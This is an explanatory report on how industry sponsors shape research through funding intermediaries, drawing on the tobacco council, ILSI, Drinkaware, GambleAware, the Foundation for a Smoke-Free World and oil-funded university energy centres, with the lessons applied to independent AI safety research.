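# Arm's-length funding of independent AI safety research with industry money

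## How a sponsor can shape research, and what separation has to achieve

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can fail or do harm, and how people can prevent it. Much of it has to examine the products of frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies have the models and the money to pay for the research. They also have an interest in the findings, because evidence that a model is dangerous can delay its release or invite regulation, and evidence that it is safe helps to sell it.

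Charities and governments also pay for such research, but on a far smaller scale than companies that spend billions of dollars on computing alone. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, announced that it had secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, with several philanthropies among its principal supporters (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). This is a large sum for the field. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the effective altruism movement, a network of donors and researchers, spent about $40 million on AI safety worldwide in 2019. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is by far the largest charitable funder, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, and its fund for AI lists 184 grants for 2025. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes the American and British government institutes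 that test AI models as small teams that need to grow rapidly.

Arm's-length funding is an attempt to use industry's money for research without letting industry decide which questions are studied, who studies them or what is published. The sponsor is the company or industry that pays. The intermediary, which may be a charity, a university, a government agency or a purpose-built institute, receives the money and passes it on to researchers. Alyson Haslam, who studies the quality of medical evidence, outlined a simple version in Healio's *Industry-funded meta-analyses more likely to have favorable conclusions* (2023), in which independent administrators would accept industry money for specific research questions and advertise for proposals. This description leaves open who chooses the questions. If the company does, the arrangement may remove little more than its control over who does the research.

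### Six points of influence

Whether a funding arrangement separates research from its sponsor depends on which of six things the sponsor can still influence: the terms of payment, governance, the research agenda, the selection of grantees, publication, and access to data or models.

The terms of payment set how much the sponsor gives, for how long and on what conditions. Lisa Bero, a professor of medicine and public health who studies bias in research, said at the workshop behind the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) that researchers had told her of funders who come back and suggest changes to the contract. A sponsor that can stop paying also creates renewal dependence, meaning that the intermediary needs to please the sponsor to survive. Unlike a yearly grant, an endowment ends that dependence, because the sponsor hands over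 the capital once and for all.

Governance concerns who sits on the intermediary's board, appoints its director and writes its rules. In the best-known case, tobacco companies founded their own research council. Companies also help shape rules that reach well beyond one institute. According to Bero, 26 of the 165 names on the Brussels declaration, a statement of principles for using science in policy making, had affiliations with the tobacco or alcohol industries.

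A sponsor can shape the research agenda by choosing which questions to fund. According to an analysis that Bero cited, Coca-Cola was much more likely to fund research on exercise than on sugar.

A sponsor can shape research by controlling who gets the money and by what procedure. Five tobacco companies funded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which sent most of its projects through peer review but let some skip it. The projects on second-hand smoke, which were later used in court cases, all skipped review.

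A sponsor can keep a study from being published, delay it or change what it reports. When Bero and her colleagues compared a drug company's internal documents with the medical literature, they found that seven of 19 industry trials of gabapentin for nerve pain had never been published. Devji and Busse (2017) say in *Cochrane in CORR®: Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* that publication agreements with sponsors commonly constrain academic authors.

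Whoever controls access to the data, or in AI to the model, decides who can check a claim. Of the 409 industry-sponsored trials that *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examines, 123 had only industry analysts. A frontier AI developer has similar control because it decides who may study its model and how closely.

### Skewed research without a false result

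The agenda is probably the hardest of these for an outsider to police, because a sponsor can shape it without anyone doing bad science. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that, in a count of research projects sponsored by food companies, 40 percent dealt with lack of physical activity and 10 percent with highly processed food. Even if every project was sound, a reader would learn much more about exercise than about processed food, and a health ministry that wanted to tax soft drinks would find little to use. The count covers only two sponsors, Coca-Cola and a research centre belonging to Mars, because no others disclosed enough detail for analysis, as the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) notes.

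Drug companies can get a similar result by choosing what to compare their drugs with. A 2006 overview of clinical trials found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another product from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can be faultless, but doctors cannot learn from them whether a competitor's drug works better. An AI developer could similarly pay for fifty careful studies of how criminals misuse chatbots and none on whether its own training methods teach models to deceive.

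The broadest survey of how sponsors affect the choice of research topics is *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, by Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018). They searched three databases for empirical work in any field and found 36 articles. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry favours questions about products and processes it can sell. Seven drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which describe deliberate strategies such as building research agendas that support a policy position or protect the industry from litigation. The other ten reported surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that sponsorship could affect their priorities.

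These 36 articles vary in strength as evidence. A count of topics shows where the money went, but not what the same researchers would have studied without it, and drug companies can be expected to fund research on drugs. The internal documents are stronger evidence because they record intent. The interviews are the weakest, since researchers' opinions of industry's role tended to depend on whether they accepted its money. The evidence on alcohol research is even thinner. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a review of what researchers in that field have written, cautions that it reports expressed views, not empirical findings.

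### Measuring the funding effect

The funding effect is the measured tendency of sponsored studies to reach results or conclusions that suit the sponsor. The best measurements come from medicine, where funding sources are declared for thousands of similar trials. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled the evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review for Cochrane. They included 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of underlying trials at more than 8,000.

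Company-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results more often than independent studies, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favour a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies do. The proceedings of Bero's workshop give this as "about 30 times more likely", evidently a slip for 30 percent. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions more often (risk ratio 1.34, 1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their own results less often. Lundh and colleagues graded the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

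The evidence on sponsorship is weakest for harms, the outcome most relevant to AI safety. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and independent studies reported harms favourably, and the confidence interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference. Tobacco research is a closer parallel. Bero and a colleague examined reviews of the evidence on second-hand smoke and found that, after accounting for topic, year and peer review, only the sponsor was associated with the conclusion. The odds of a review calling the smoke harmless were almost 90 times higher if it had tobacco sponsorship. The difference in percentages was smaller but still very large.

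However, sponsored studies might differ from others in ways unrelated to bias. A company has good reason to fund trials of drugs it expects to work, and good results would then reflect good judgement. Lundh and colleagues found no difference by sponsor in randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and sponsored trials did better on blinding, the practice of hiding from patients and doctors who receives which treatment. Standard measures of quality therefore could not explain the favourable outcomes. The review is weaker at ruling out differences in subject matter. *Financial conflicts of interest and estimated intervention effects* points out that the review did not pool the sizes of treatment effects, and that some of the papers it included probably compared dissimilar trials.

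Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing the same drugs under different sponsors. For example, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor paid for 14 trials against its rival Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. In three trials of the same two drugs with other funding, Effexor did better once. Across psychiatric drugs, a drug looked 49 percent more effective (0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35) when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than when it faced the same competitors without that sponsorship. Oostrom also confirmed part of the objection, finding that companies do test more effective drugs and pick weaker comparators, but the 49 percent difference remains with both held fixed.

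Most of that remainder came from unpublished trials. When Oostrom added them to the data, the effect shrank, whereas adjusting for dosage, trial length and patient type changed little. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, though other disclosure practices changed in the same years. A sponsor who controls publication may therefore be able to make a product look better than it is without influencing the research in any other way. Because the method holds the research question constant, it cannot detect influence over which questions researchers ask.

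*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) reached a less settled result. It combined eight studies, covering 2,725 trials, that compared treatment effects by funding. Overall, it found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and effect size. It then divided the studies by what each had measured. Those that looked only at whether a company had paid showed no exaggeration, while those that looked at whether the company could influence the trial showed an average exaggeration of 12 percent (3 to 21 percent). Andreas Lundh is an author of both this review and the Cochrane one, so the two do not come from opposing groups.

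If the division holds up, it is about the best argument for arm's-length funding, because it attributes the damage to the sponsor's influence over a trial rather than to the money itself. It may not hold up, because the finding comes from a subgroup, though one planned in advance, and Nejstgaard and colleagues call for confirmation. A larger project by an overlapping team has assembled 4,936 trials and compares those that address the same medical question. In *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from about a fifth of the data, where anything below 1 means larger reported benefits in commercially funded trials. That ratio concerns commercial funding itself, and it fits poorly with the idea that money without influence is harmless.

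The most-cited trials of 2019 to 2022 also suggest sponsor influence, though they are weaker evidence. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Shared funding may have reduced the sponsor's control, but it is equally possible that companies choose to be the only funder when they test the drugs they trust most.

### Three tests of independence

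Disclosure is the usual remedy for sponsor influence, but Bero thinks it makes the biases easier to study without removing them. Separation has to go further and leave researchers free to ask questions the sponsor would rather avoid, and to publish the answers. Nearly every intermediary will promise this in its charter, so its record is a better guide. The three tests of that record are whether the intermediary published results against the sponsor's interest, whether the money continued afterwards, and whether outside reviewers found no skew in the work as a whole.

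Publication of unwelcome results is the most direct evidence of independence, because it shows that the sponsor could not or did not block them. But it doesn't reveal which studies nobody proposed. A research body could publish a damaging paper every year on a product's minor faults and never study the main one. A lack of damaging papers is just as hard to interpret, since there may have been nothing damaging to find. The size of the result also matters, because a sponsor can easily tolerate a finding that does it no harm.

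Continued payment shows that the arrangement survived a conflict, but not why the sponsor kept paying. A company may continue its grants because it accepts unwelcome science, because the association is good for its reputation, or because the law requires it to. Continued payment is almost meaningless as a test when a sponsor has already handed over an endowment, because there is no further payment to withhold. It also can't reveal self-censorship, since the grant continues and the payment record looks excellent if researchers soften their findings for fear of losing the money.

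Outside review can catch what the other two tests miss, provided reviewers compare the whole body of work with research that the sponsor did not fund. The usual tools for judging single studies do not detect the funding effect, and Bero told Medical Xpress (*Industry funding biases drug trial*, 2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases". Reviewers may also have financial ties, and Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019), in *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, advise readers to be sceptical of the conclusions of reviews by people with such ties. Finally, reviewers can assess only what they can see. According to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, outsiders could examine how tobacco companies shaped research only because millions of pages of the companies' internal documents became public.

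## Research bodies and charities founded by the industry they study

The weakest way for an industry to separate itself from the researchers it funds is to found a body with a scientific or charitable purpose and fund it voluntarily. The body may have eminent advisers and honest grant procedures, but its sponsors can usually still fill its board, set its budget each year and close it down. They therefore keep two of the six points of influence (governance and the terms of payment), regardless of the charter's provisions on the other four. The tobacco companies' internal documents show most clearly what sponsors can do with those two.

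### The Council for Tobacco Research

In 1953 an influential paper linked smoking to cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies that they would do better to support science than to shun it. In January 1954 seven cigarette makers and seven other tobacco businesses formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research ten years later. They announced it in 448 newspapers under the heading "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", with a research director "of unimpeachable integrity" and an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry".

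Hill's firm, Hill & Knowlton, ran the committee for its first few years and was frank about its purpose. In a 1954 memo quoted in *Science*'s *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996), the firm wrote that the underlying aim at that stage should be "reassurance of the public". That June, after a press conference to introduce the new scientific director, it wrote that the committee now had the basis for "a long-range plan of public relations", the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. The companies also had a model to copy in the sugar industry, which had set up its own research foundation in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that the committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as its associate scientific director.

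The scientific side of the organisation was nevertheless respectable. Its first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a leading cancer geneticist and a former president of the University of Michigan. Little (1960) said in *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* that he and the advisory board had made about $3.5 million in grants in six years. The board, which grew from nine members to 15, rated applications from outside scientists, and the scientific director followed its ratings closely in awarding grants.

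Harmon McAllister, who worked for the council for 21 years and became its scientific director and vice-president, gave the fullest defence of it when he testified for the tobacco companies in a federal lawsuit. In *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, he said the council spent about $317 million on research. This paid for 1,335 grants to about 1,200 investigators, who produced at least 6,400 publications. McAllister said that no cigarette company chose these grants or told a grantee what to publish. He attended 39 meetings where the advisory board reviewed applications, and he said that nobody at any of them discussed whether the industry would like a project.

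McAllister was still a paid consultant to the council when he testified, but scientists with less at stake agreed with much of this. Peter Vogt, a cancer virologist who sat on the advisory board, told Science that the board was as clean as any review panel at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Inder Verma of the Salk Institute said he had applied because he respected the scientists who would judge his proposal. Vogt had also received council grants, and 16 of the 43 people who ever served on the board received them while they were members. They left the room when their own applications came up.

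The council's governance was much weaker than its grant procedure. For many years its board of directors, a separate body from the scientific advisers, consisted of two representatives from each cigarette maker. The directors approved a budget every year, and the companies paid it. Until 1991 every chairman was a retired tobacco executive. Company scientists helped choose the first advisers, and one senior company scientist regularly sat in on the advisers' meetings until 1992. McAllister conceded that the manufacturers "in effect owned CTR" and could have controlled it whenever they liked, but argued that they never used this power over the ordinary grants.

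In 1978 the directors resolved that the council could fund a project only if its lawyer considered the work legally permissible. The lawyer, who McAllister understood also represented one or more of the companies, began to review some of the applications. He warned that research on the central nervous system could look like product development, which might raise antitrust problems. Sheldon Sommers, who chaired the advisory board, saw no such problem in a proposed study of how nicotine, the drug that keeps people smoking, affects the nervous system. He protested that the council had become a prisoner of its legal advice, and considered resigning. The council approved the study about two months later and supported the work for eleven years. McAllister can fairly count this as a victory for the scientists, but they had to win it against a lawyer whom the directors had brought into the procedure.

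### The projects that lawyers chose

The companies had less need to interfere with ordinary grants because they had another route for sensitive work. Between 1966 and 1991, according to records given to Congress, about $18 million went through the council to 139 "special projects" that the companies and their lawyers had selected. None went through the council's normal scientific review. James Glenn, its head at the time, told Congress that the council had "merely acted as the administrative agent". The $18 million equals about 6 percent of the council's research spending as McAllister counted it, which excluded these projects.

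In a 1978 memo, Ernest Pepples, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote that special projects were "designed to find scientists and medical doctors who might serve as industry witnesses", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). In 1981 the council turned down Henry Rothschild, a Louisiana State University researcher who studied genetic and environmental causes of lung cancer. Industry lawyers then funded him as a special project, and he later testified for the industry before Congress. Theodor Sterling, an epidemiologist who argued that official estimates of deaths from smoking were far too high, received $5.8 million, nearly a third of the total.

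Both men denied that the money had influenced them. Rothschild said there was no quid pro quo, and Sterling said he had not known until recently that lawyers were involved. A lawyer at one of the firms concerned said that the work was not secret and that grantees could publish it. Even if all of this is true, it would not make the projects independent, because a lawyer who can pick a scientist whose views are already known has no need to change the scientist's findings. The failure was in how grantees were selected, and the other safeguards could not make up for it.

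Lawyers also gave the companies some control over publication. In a 1992 opinion, the federal judge H. Lee Sarokin concluded that the industry had lawyers handle this work because it thought it could then withhold damaging results as confidential legal communications. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a review of leaked company papers, concluded that scientific merit "played little role in the selection" of outside projects. Judge Gladys Kessler similarly found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that the main purpose of such projects was to develop favourable witnesses for Congress, regulators and the courts, in a passage reproduced in SourceWatch's *CTR Special Projects*.

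### How good grants helped the companies

Most of the council's ordinary grants probably were what it claimed. Many paid for work on cancer genes, cell receptors, gene regulation and immunology, and some of the grantees later won Nobel Prizes. But the work had little to do with whether cigarettes made people ill. Sarokin described the council's grants as generally unrelated to the core health issues, and the special projects as directly relevant to them. The industry thus gave the questions that could hurt it to its lawyers rather than to independent scientists.

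Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, an account by critics of the industry, goes further, claiming that the committee rarely supported research that might reveal a link with cancer. There were some exceptions, so the companies evidently did not control the whole agenda. In 1977 Pepples was "somewhat jarred" to discover that the council was paying scientists to inject mice with tobacco smoke condensate to see if tumours grew. He called these "red light" tests and feared what would happen if they came out in court. In 1979 Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist with a council grant, published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* showing that smokers had higher rates of heart disease than non-smokers.

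The industry may not have needed to forbid research on the decisive question. The council mostly waited for scientists to send in proposals and funded the ones its advisers liked best, so its agenda followed the interests of academic biologists. The National Institutes of Health had the same difficulty. At a meeting in 1968, one of its officials complained of receiving few proposals that were "right on target" in smoking and health, and said that contracts with chosen researchers were the best way to get specific answers. The council did use such contracts, mainly for studies in which animals inhaled smoke. It spent about $15 million on them, compared with over $300 million on grants, and stopped using them in the early 1980s. An intermediary can therefore neglect the decisive question without rejecting any good applications, if nobody is responsible for making sure the research gets done.

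Pepples saw a legal advantage in this distance. He wrote in 1978 that a cigarette maker needed to know the state of the science, but that research in its own laboratories could "become the smoking pistol in a lawsuit" if it went wrong. Work that the council supported "in a non-directed and independent fashion" carried less of that risk, so the companies were paying partly for some real independence.

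The tobacco companies also funded the council to improve their reputation. In 1990 R.J. Reynolds wrote to the principal of a New York school whose pupils had asked about the dangers of smoking. The company cited the council as evidence of its sincerity and said that scientists still did not know what caused the diseases associated with smoking. When Glenn defended the council before Congress in 1994, he named three grantees who had later won Nobel Prizes. One of them, Harold Varmus, had taken a grant in the 1980s because his laboratory was deeply in debt. He later said there was some legitimacy to the complaint that the industry used people like him. Of the 95 medical schools that answered a 1992 survey by the American Medical Association, 52 had received tobacco money.

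The council could publicly play down results it did not welcome. After Friedman's study appeared, the council issued a press release stating that he had not suggested cause and effect and that smoking "may or may not be hazardous". Friedman thought it was an exaggeration to say the council had trashed him, but he called the release inappropriate and said he would have difficulty taking the council's money again.

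The council's harm did not depend on any study being bad, but some grantees thought the industry's role did not matter as long as the science was good. *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* describes a council adviser named Sato who liked a joke about a doctor whose basement machine turned dirty money into clean money. He meant that how a scientist uses money matters more than where it comes from. This is a fair defence of a single study, but a committee at Massachusetts General Hospital found a broader problem in 1994. It concluded that the council had not interfered directly with its grantees' research but had "exploited their reputations" for the industry's benefit. The hospital then barred its researchers from taking the council's money. In *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012), the historian Allan Brandt argues more broadly that the industry's campaign to create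 a scientific controversy depended on giving academics conflicts of interest.

The council does quite well on the first two tests of independence. A grantee published a result that hurt the sponsors, and the companies kept paying for almost two more decades, until a legal settlement required them to dissolve the council in 1998. The problem is visible only in the third test, which looks at the programme as a whole.

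### Food companies and the International Life Sciences Institute

The International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) is a non-profit organisation for research on nutrition and food safety. A Coca-Cola executive founded it in 1978, and food companies finance it. Many of these companies now disclose which research they fund, but Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Are industry-funded charities promoting "advocacy-led studies" or "evidence-based science"?* that they also give money to charities, which in turn support research and promote policies that suit industry. A reader who sees the charity's name on a paper may not know who funds the charity. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* lists ILSI among the seemingly independent organisations through which tobacco companies had also paid for research.

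The best evidence on ILSI comes from emails. U.S. Right to Know, a group that investigates the food industry, obtained 15,078 pages of correspondence with researchers at four American universities through freedom-of-information requests. Steele, Ruskin and Stuckler (2020) searched these pages for *Pushing partnerships* and concluded that ILSI promotes industry positions. Gary Ruskin belongs to the group that made the requests, and the four universities are not a random sample, so the emails cannot show how much of ILSI's research was skewed, though they can show what its backers wanted from it. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* summarises work by Susan Greenhalgh, who studied ILSI's part in obesity policy and also found that it served its corporate funders. Some scientists worked with ILSI because they shared its views, while others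 may not have realised that the funders controlled its agenda.

ILSI has responded to such criticism by writing rules. From 2007 it published guidance on conflicts of interest in nutrition research, and it later worked on principles of scientific integrity for science in general. These rules are a weak defence because they did not come from outsiders. *Beyond nutrition and physical activity* reports that food companies paid for ILSI's first work on conflicts of interest and account for 38 percent of the authorship of its publications on integrity. ILSI also proposed requiring applicants for research grants to first obtain a certificate based on its principles. According to the same study, these principles neglect the risks of taking corporate money. ILSI's sponsors therefore influenced both the agenda and the standards by which others would judge the research.

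Coca-Cola funded the launch of the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of academics who argued that discussions of obesity paid too much attention to diet and too little to exercise. The group disbanded in 2015, within months of press reports about its funding.

### Drinkaware and what drinkers learn about cancer

Alcohol companies fund Drinkaware, a British charity founded in 2007 that gives the public information about alcohol. It mostly passes on other people's research, so the question is whether the companies influence what it publishes. Its information on cancer is the obvious test, because drinkers who know about the risk may buy less alcohol.

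In 2018 Mark Petticrew and colleagues published an analysis of what 27 industry-funded organisations around the world, including Drinkaware, told people about alcohol and cancer. They found three main tactics, which *Reply to Comment on Maani Hessari* sums up. The first was to deny or leave out the evidence that drinking raises the risk of cancer. The second was to mention cancer but misrepresent the risk. The third was to distract from alcohol's own effect on common cancers by discussing other matters.

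Drinkaware disputed the findings. Larsen, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of alcohol and breast cancer risk information on Drinkaware's website*, argued that the analysis had ignored much of what the charity published, as well as the order and prominence in which it appeared. This is a reasonable objection to a content analysis, since a sentence that looks evasive alone may look different beside a clear warning. A further study, *Alcohol Industry CSR Organisations*, examined such charities' tweets for signs of independence. Sim, Chick and colleagues (2019), the members of Drinkaware's medical advisory panel, replied in *Comment on Maani Hessari* that Drinkaware was an independent charity with a purpose agreed with the government, and that the critics had no factual basis for calling it a protector of the alcohol market.

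The writers' ties to Drinkaware weaken all of these defences. John Larsen worked for the charity, and six of the nine people who signed the 2018 article also signed the 2019 letter as members of Drinkaware's advisory panel. They may well be right about particular pages of the website.

Public Health England, then a government health agency, is a more useful source because it was Drinkaware's partner and wanted their joint campaign to succeed. In the week before the launch, its head emailed Drinkaware about whether alcohol causes cancer or only contributes to it. *The Perils of Partnership* reproduces the email, in which he wrote, "We believe the evidence says cause", and asked for every effort to settle the matter by the next day. To its credit, Drinkaware then agreed to commission a review of its website and other materials jointly with the agency. But its advisory panel had not settled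 a basic point of medical wording before the government raised it.

*Do alcohol industry-funded organisations act to correct misinformation?* tested whether such organisations correct themselves after criticism. It re-examined seven industry-funded websites, including Drinkaware's, that earlier work had found to misrepresent the evidence on alcohol in pregnancy and infancy. The most common problems were missing information, pages that did not work properly, and an order of presentation that obscured the meaning. Only five of the sites had any information for consumers on the subject. Omissions are hard to attribute to a sponsor, since any charity has to leave something out, but they are more suspicious when charities in several countries with the same kind of sponsor leave out the same kind of information.

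*Distilling the curriculum*, a study of the alcohol industry's teaching materials, quotes Drinkaware's description of itself as an independent charity that works alongside doctors, the alcohol industry and the government. Independent trustees and medical advisers can make that description partly true, but they do little to reduce the charity's dependence on having its funding renewed, because the companies can still decide whether to go on paying.

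### GambleAware and voluntary donations

GambleAware, a British charity that paid for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, was better designed than the tobacco council. Gambling companies funded it but were not supposed to decide what it studied. Forward, Bramley and colleagues explain in the declaration of interests for *Assessing potential brief screening questions for use within different social care-related contexts* that the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, chose the research questions and decided what GambleAware would fund, with the government's needs in mind.

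GambleAware's funding arrangement failed because gambling companies chose how much to give. Their licences required a yearly contribution but did not set the amount. GambleAware asked for 0.1 percent of what a company kept from its customers' stakes after paying out winnings, but companies could give more or only a token amount. The budget for research on gambling harm therefore depended on the goodwill of companies whose products might be causing it. A statutory levy replaced the donations in 2025.

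*Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom* argues that no organisation should hold research money if it depends on the industry "for its existence and future". It proposes a compulsory levy of 1 percent, ten times the rate that GambleAware asked for, to be distributed by an unconnected body such as the Medical Research Council. Its argument rests on how the funding is structured, which is weaker evidence than a memo in which a lawyer explains why he chose a scientist. But it does identify a problem that the regulator's role could not solve, because a regulator that chooses an awkward research question still cannot fund the work if donations fall short.

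GambleAware's position as the dominant funder also made it hard to find independent people to judge it. Four of the contributors to the paper by Forward and colleagues had received its research grants, and three of these had also received money from GamCare, a charity in the treatment network that GambleAware funded. They declared this funding. But in a small field with one dominant funder, most people with the expertise to assess its research programme have probably taken its money or hope to.

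### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

By 2017 the tobacco industry's history was so well known that a new research body had to offer much stronger assurances. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts that Judge Kessler's ruling had also barred American tobacco companies from re-creating the council in form or function. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* describes the launch of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, a non-profit whose stated aim was to end smoking. Derek Yach, who had once led the World Health Organization's work against tobacco, announced it in September 2017. Its only funder was Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes and heated tobacco products. The company pledged $80 million a year for 12 years, or almost $1 billion. That was about three times what the old council had spent on research in its whole history, without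 adjusting for inflation.

The multi-year pledge partly solved the problem of renewal, since the foundation did not have to ask for money every year. Its founding documents also promised independence from the company. Philip Morris had made a similar pledge in the 1990s, promising $15 million a year for 15 years to a basic research institute under the biologist Sydney Brenner, who said the money came without strings. The institute originally had the company's name in its title but soon dropped it to avoid any suspicion of control.

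Health organisations rejected the new foundation almost at once. According to *Heated tobacco products*, the deans of 17 schools of public health in the United States and Canada said in January 2018 that their schools would not work with it, because they considered its money tobacco money. The World Health Organization (WHO) had taken the same position in 2017. *Public health round-up* reports that when the foundation proposed a collaboration in 2019, WHO's director-general refused and urged governments to do the same. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* attributes this rejection entirely to the foundation's funding and its position as an industry proxy, not to the policies it advocated.

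The deans' refusal was somewhat unfair, because the foundation did not yet have much of a research record against which to judge its promises of independence. But they had reason to doubt that well-drafted clauses would be enough. The foundation wanted to promote heated tobacco and similar products as less harmful alternatives to cigarettes, and its only funder sold them. Even if every grantee were free to publish, a research agenda built around that idea would suit the company's business.

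The foundation's later record gave its critics more evidence. Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, compared the foundation's work from 2017 to 2021 with a list of methods that companies have used to influence science. They found marked similarities, including the production of research friendly to the tobacco industry. This method has a clear risk, because people who look for known tactics tend to find them, but the researchers began collecting the material as it appeared and did not choose it in hindsight.

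An intermediary can hide a sponsor even when nobody intends it to. A doctor who wrote an article on smoking during the COVID-19 pandemic declared that neither he nor the research company he directed had received money from the tobacco industry. The journal later published a *Correction* (2021) stating that his company had received grants from the foundation, though not for that article. He may have believed that a grant from a non-profit foundation did not count as tobacco money, but readers needed to know about it to judge the article.

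In 2023 the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World and Philip Morris International ended their agreement with a final payment. The following year the foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking and said it would accept no more money from tobacco companies. It no longer has to please its founder to get further payments, but it still operates on the money its founder already paid.

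## University energy centres paid for by oil companies

A university is a stronger intermediary than a charity founded by the sponsor, because an oil company cannot close the university or appoint its president, and tenured professors keep their jobs when a grant ends. These protections apply to the university as a whole, but in a research centre funded by one company, the contract determines who sits on the governing board, who picks the projects and how long the sponsor can delay a paper.

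*Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024), a report by Democratic staff of the House Oversight and Senate Budget committees, estimates that six fossil fuel companies spent $700 million on academic research programmes between 2010 and 2020. Universities had good reason to want the money. American government spending on energy research averaged $3.6 billion a year from 1993 to 2006, 60 percent less than in 1979, according to Washburn's *Big Oil Goes to College* (2010), a study for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

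### The main agreements

MIT had one of the earliest of these programmes. Exxon funded the 1991 launch of the university's Joint Program on the Science and Policy of Global Change, according to *Beyond Denial*, an investigation by Stone (2026) for the news organisations Drilled and ProPublica. Chevron, Shell and BP later supported the programme, which developed influential climate models. MIT says that Exxon did not direct its research agenda.

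Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative began in 2000 with about $15 million from BP over ten years and $5 million from the car maker Ford. BP renewed its support three times and gave more than $56 million in all. The initiative looked for ways to limit climate change while people kept using fossil fuels. It concentrated on carbon capture and storage, or trapping carbon dioxide from smokestacks and burying it.

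Stanford launched the Global Climate and Energy Project in December 2002 to do fundamental research on energy technologies that emit less greenhouse gas. ExxonMobil, General Electric, Toyota and the oilfield services company Schlumberger together committed $225 million.

The Energy Biosciences Institute was larger still. In November 2007 BP agreed to pay $500 million over ten years to the University of California at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government laboratory that Berkeley manages. Most of the money was for biofuels. Washburn estimated that the grant would equal about 0.26 percent of BP's profits over the period. It was therefore a minor expense for BP, but the researchers would have struggled to replace it. Shell later funded the institute too, with $25 million over five years.

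### Ten contracts compared

Washburn examined ten contracts between energy companies and universities, including Stanford's and Berkeley's but not Princeton's. She obtained most of them through public records requests. The contracts covered $833 million in confirmed industry funding over ten years. A lawyer analysed them against standards that a Cornell University faculty committee had developed for large corporate alliances, and a law professor reviewed his analysis.

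| Clause | What Washburn found in the ten contracts |
|---|---|
| Governing board | No academic majority in 9; full sponsor control in 4 |
| Overall research agenda | Sponsors largely defined it in 8 |
| Choice of proposals | Sponsors could control evaluation and selection in 8 |
| Independent peer review | Required in none |
| How to apply for money | No adequate explanation in 8 |
| Publication | Right to publish affirmed in 9; delays of more than 60 days possible in all 10 |
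| Rights to inventions | Strong exclusive rights for sponsors in 7 |
| Sharing results with other academics | Strong protection in 4 |
| Financial conflicts of interest | No specific rules in 9 |

Board seats probably matter most, because a sponsor that controls the board can usually settle the other questions as they arise. At Stanford the four sponsors held all four votes, and the contract let them decide whether to use peer review. Stanford replied that it did use peer review and had published its procedures. Washburn's legal experts answered that the sponsors could change or abandon an informal system at any time.

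Berkeley kept more control. BP and the academic side each had four votes on the board for the open part of the institute. A committee with an academic majority chose the open projects, although BP had to approve the final awards. BP also ran a separate proprietary part, staffed by its own employees.

An academic majority does not guarantee impartial selection, however. In 2008 seven of the eight members of Berkeley's committee were academics, but the institute's website listed five members as lead researchers on BP-funded projects. By September 2010 the committee had 11 academics, ten of whom led or worked as principal researchers on BP-funded projects. Washburn does not show that anyone voted money to their own laboratory, and in a specialised field the best judges are often also the best applicants. The usual remedy is for members to leave the room when their own applications come up, as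 even the tobacco council's advisers did, but none of the ten contracts barred committee members from awarding money to themselves.

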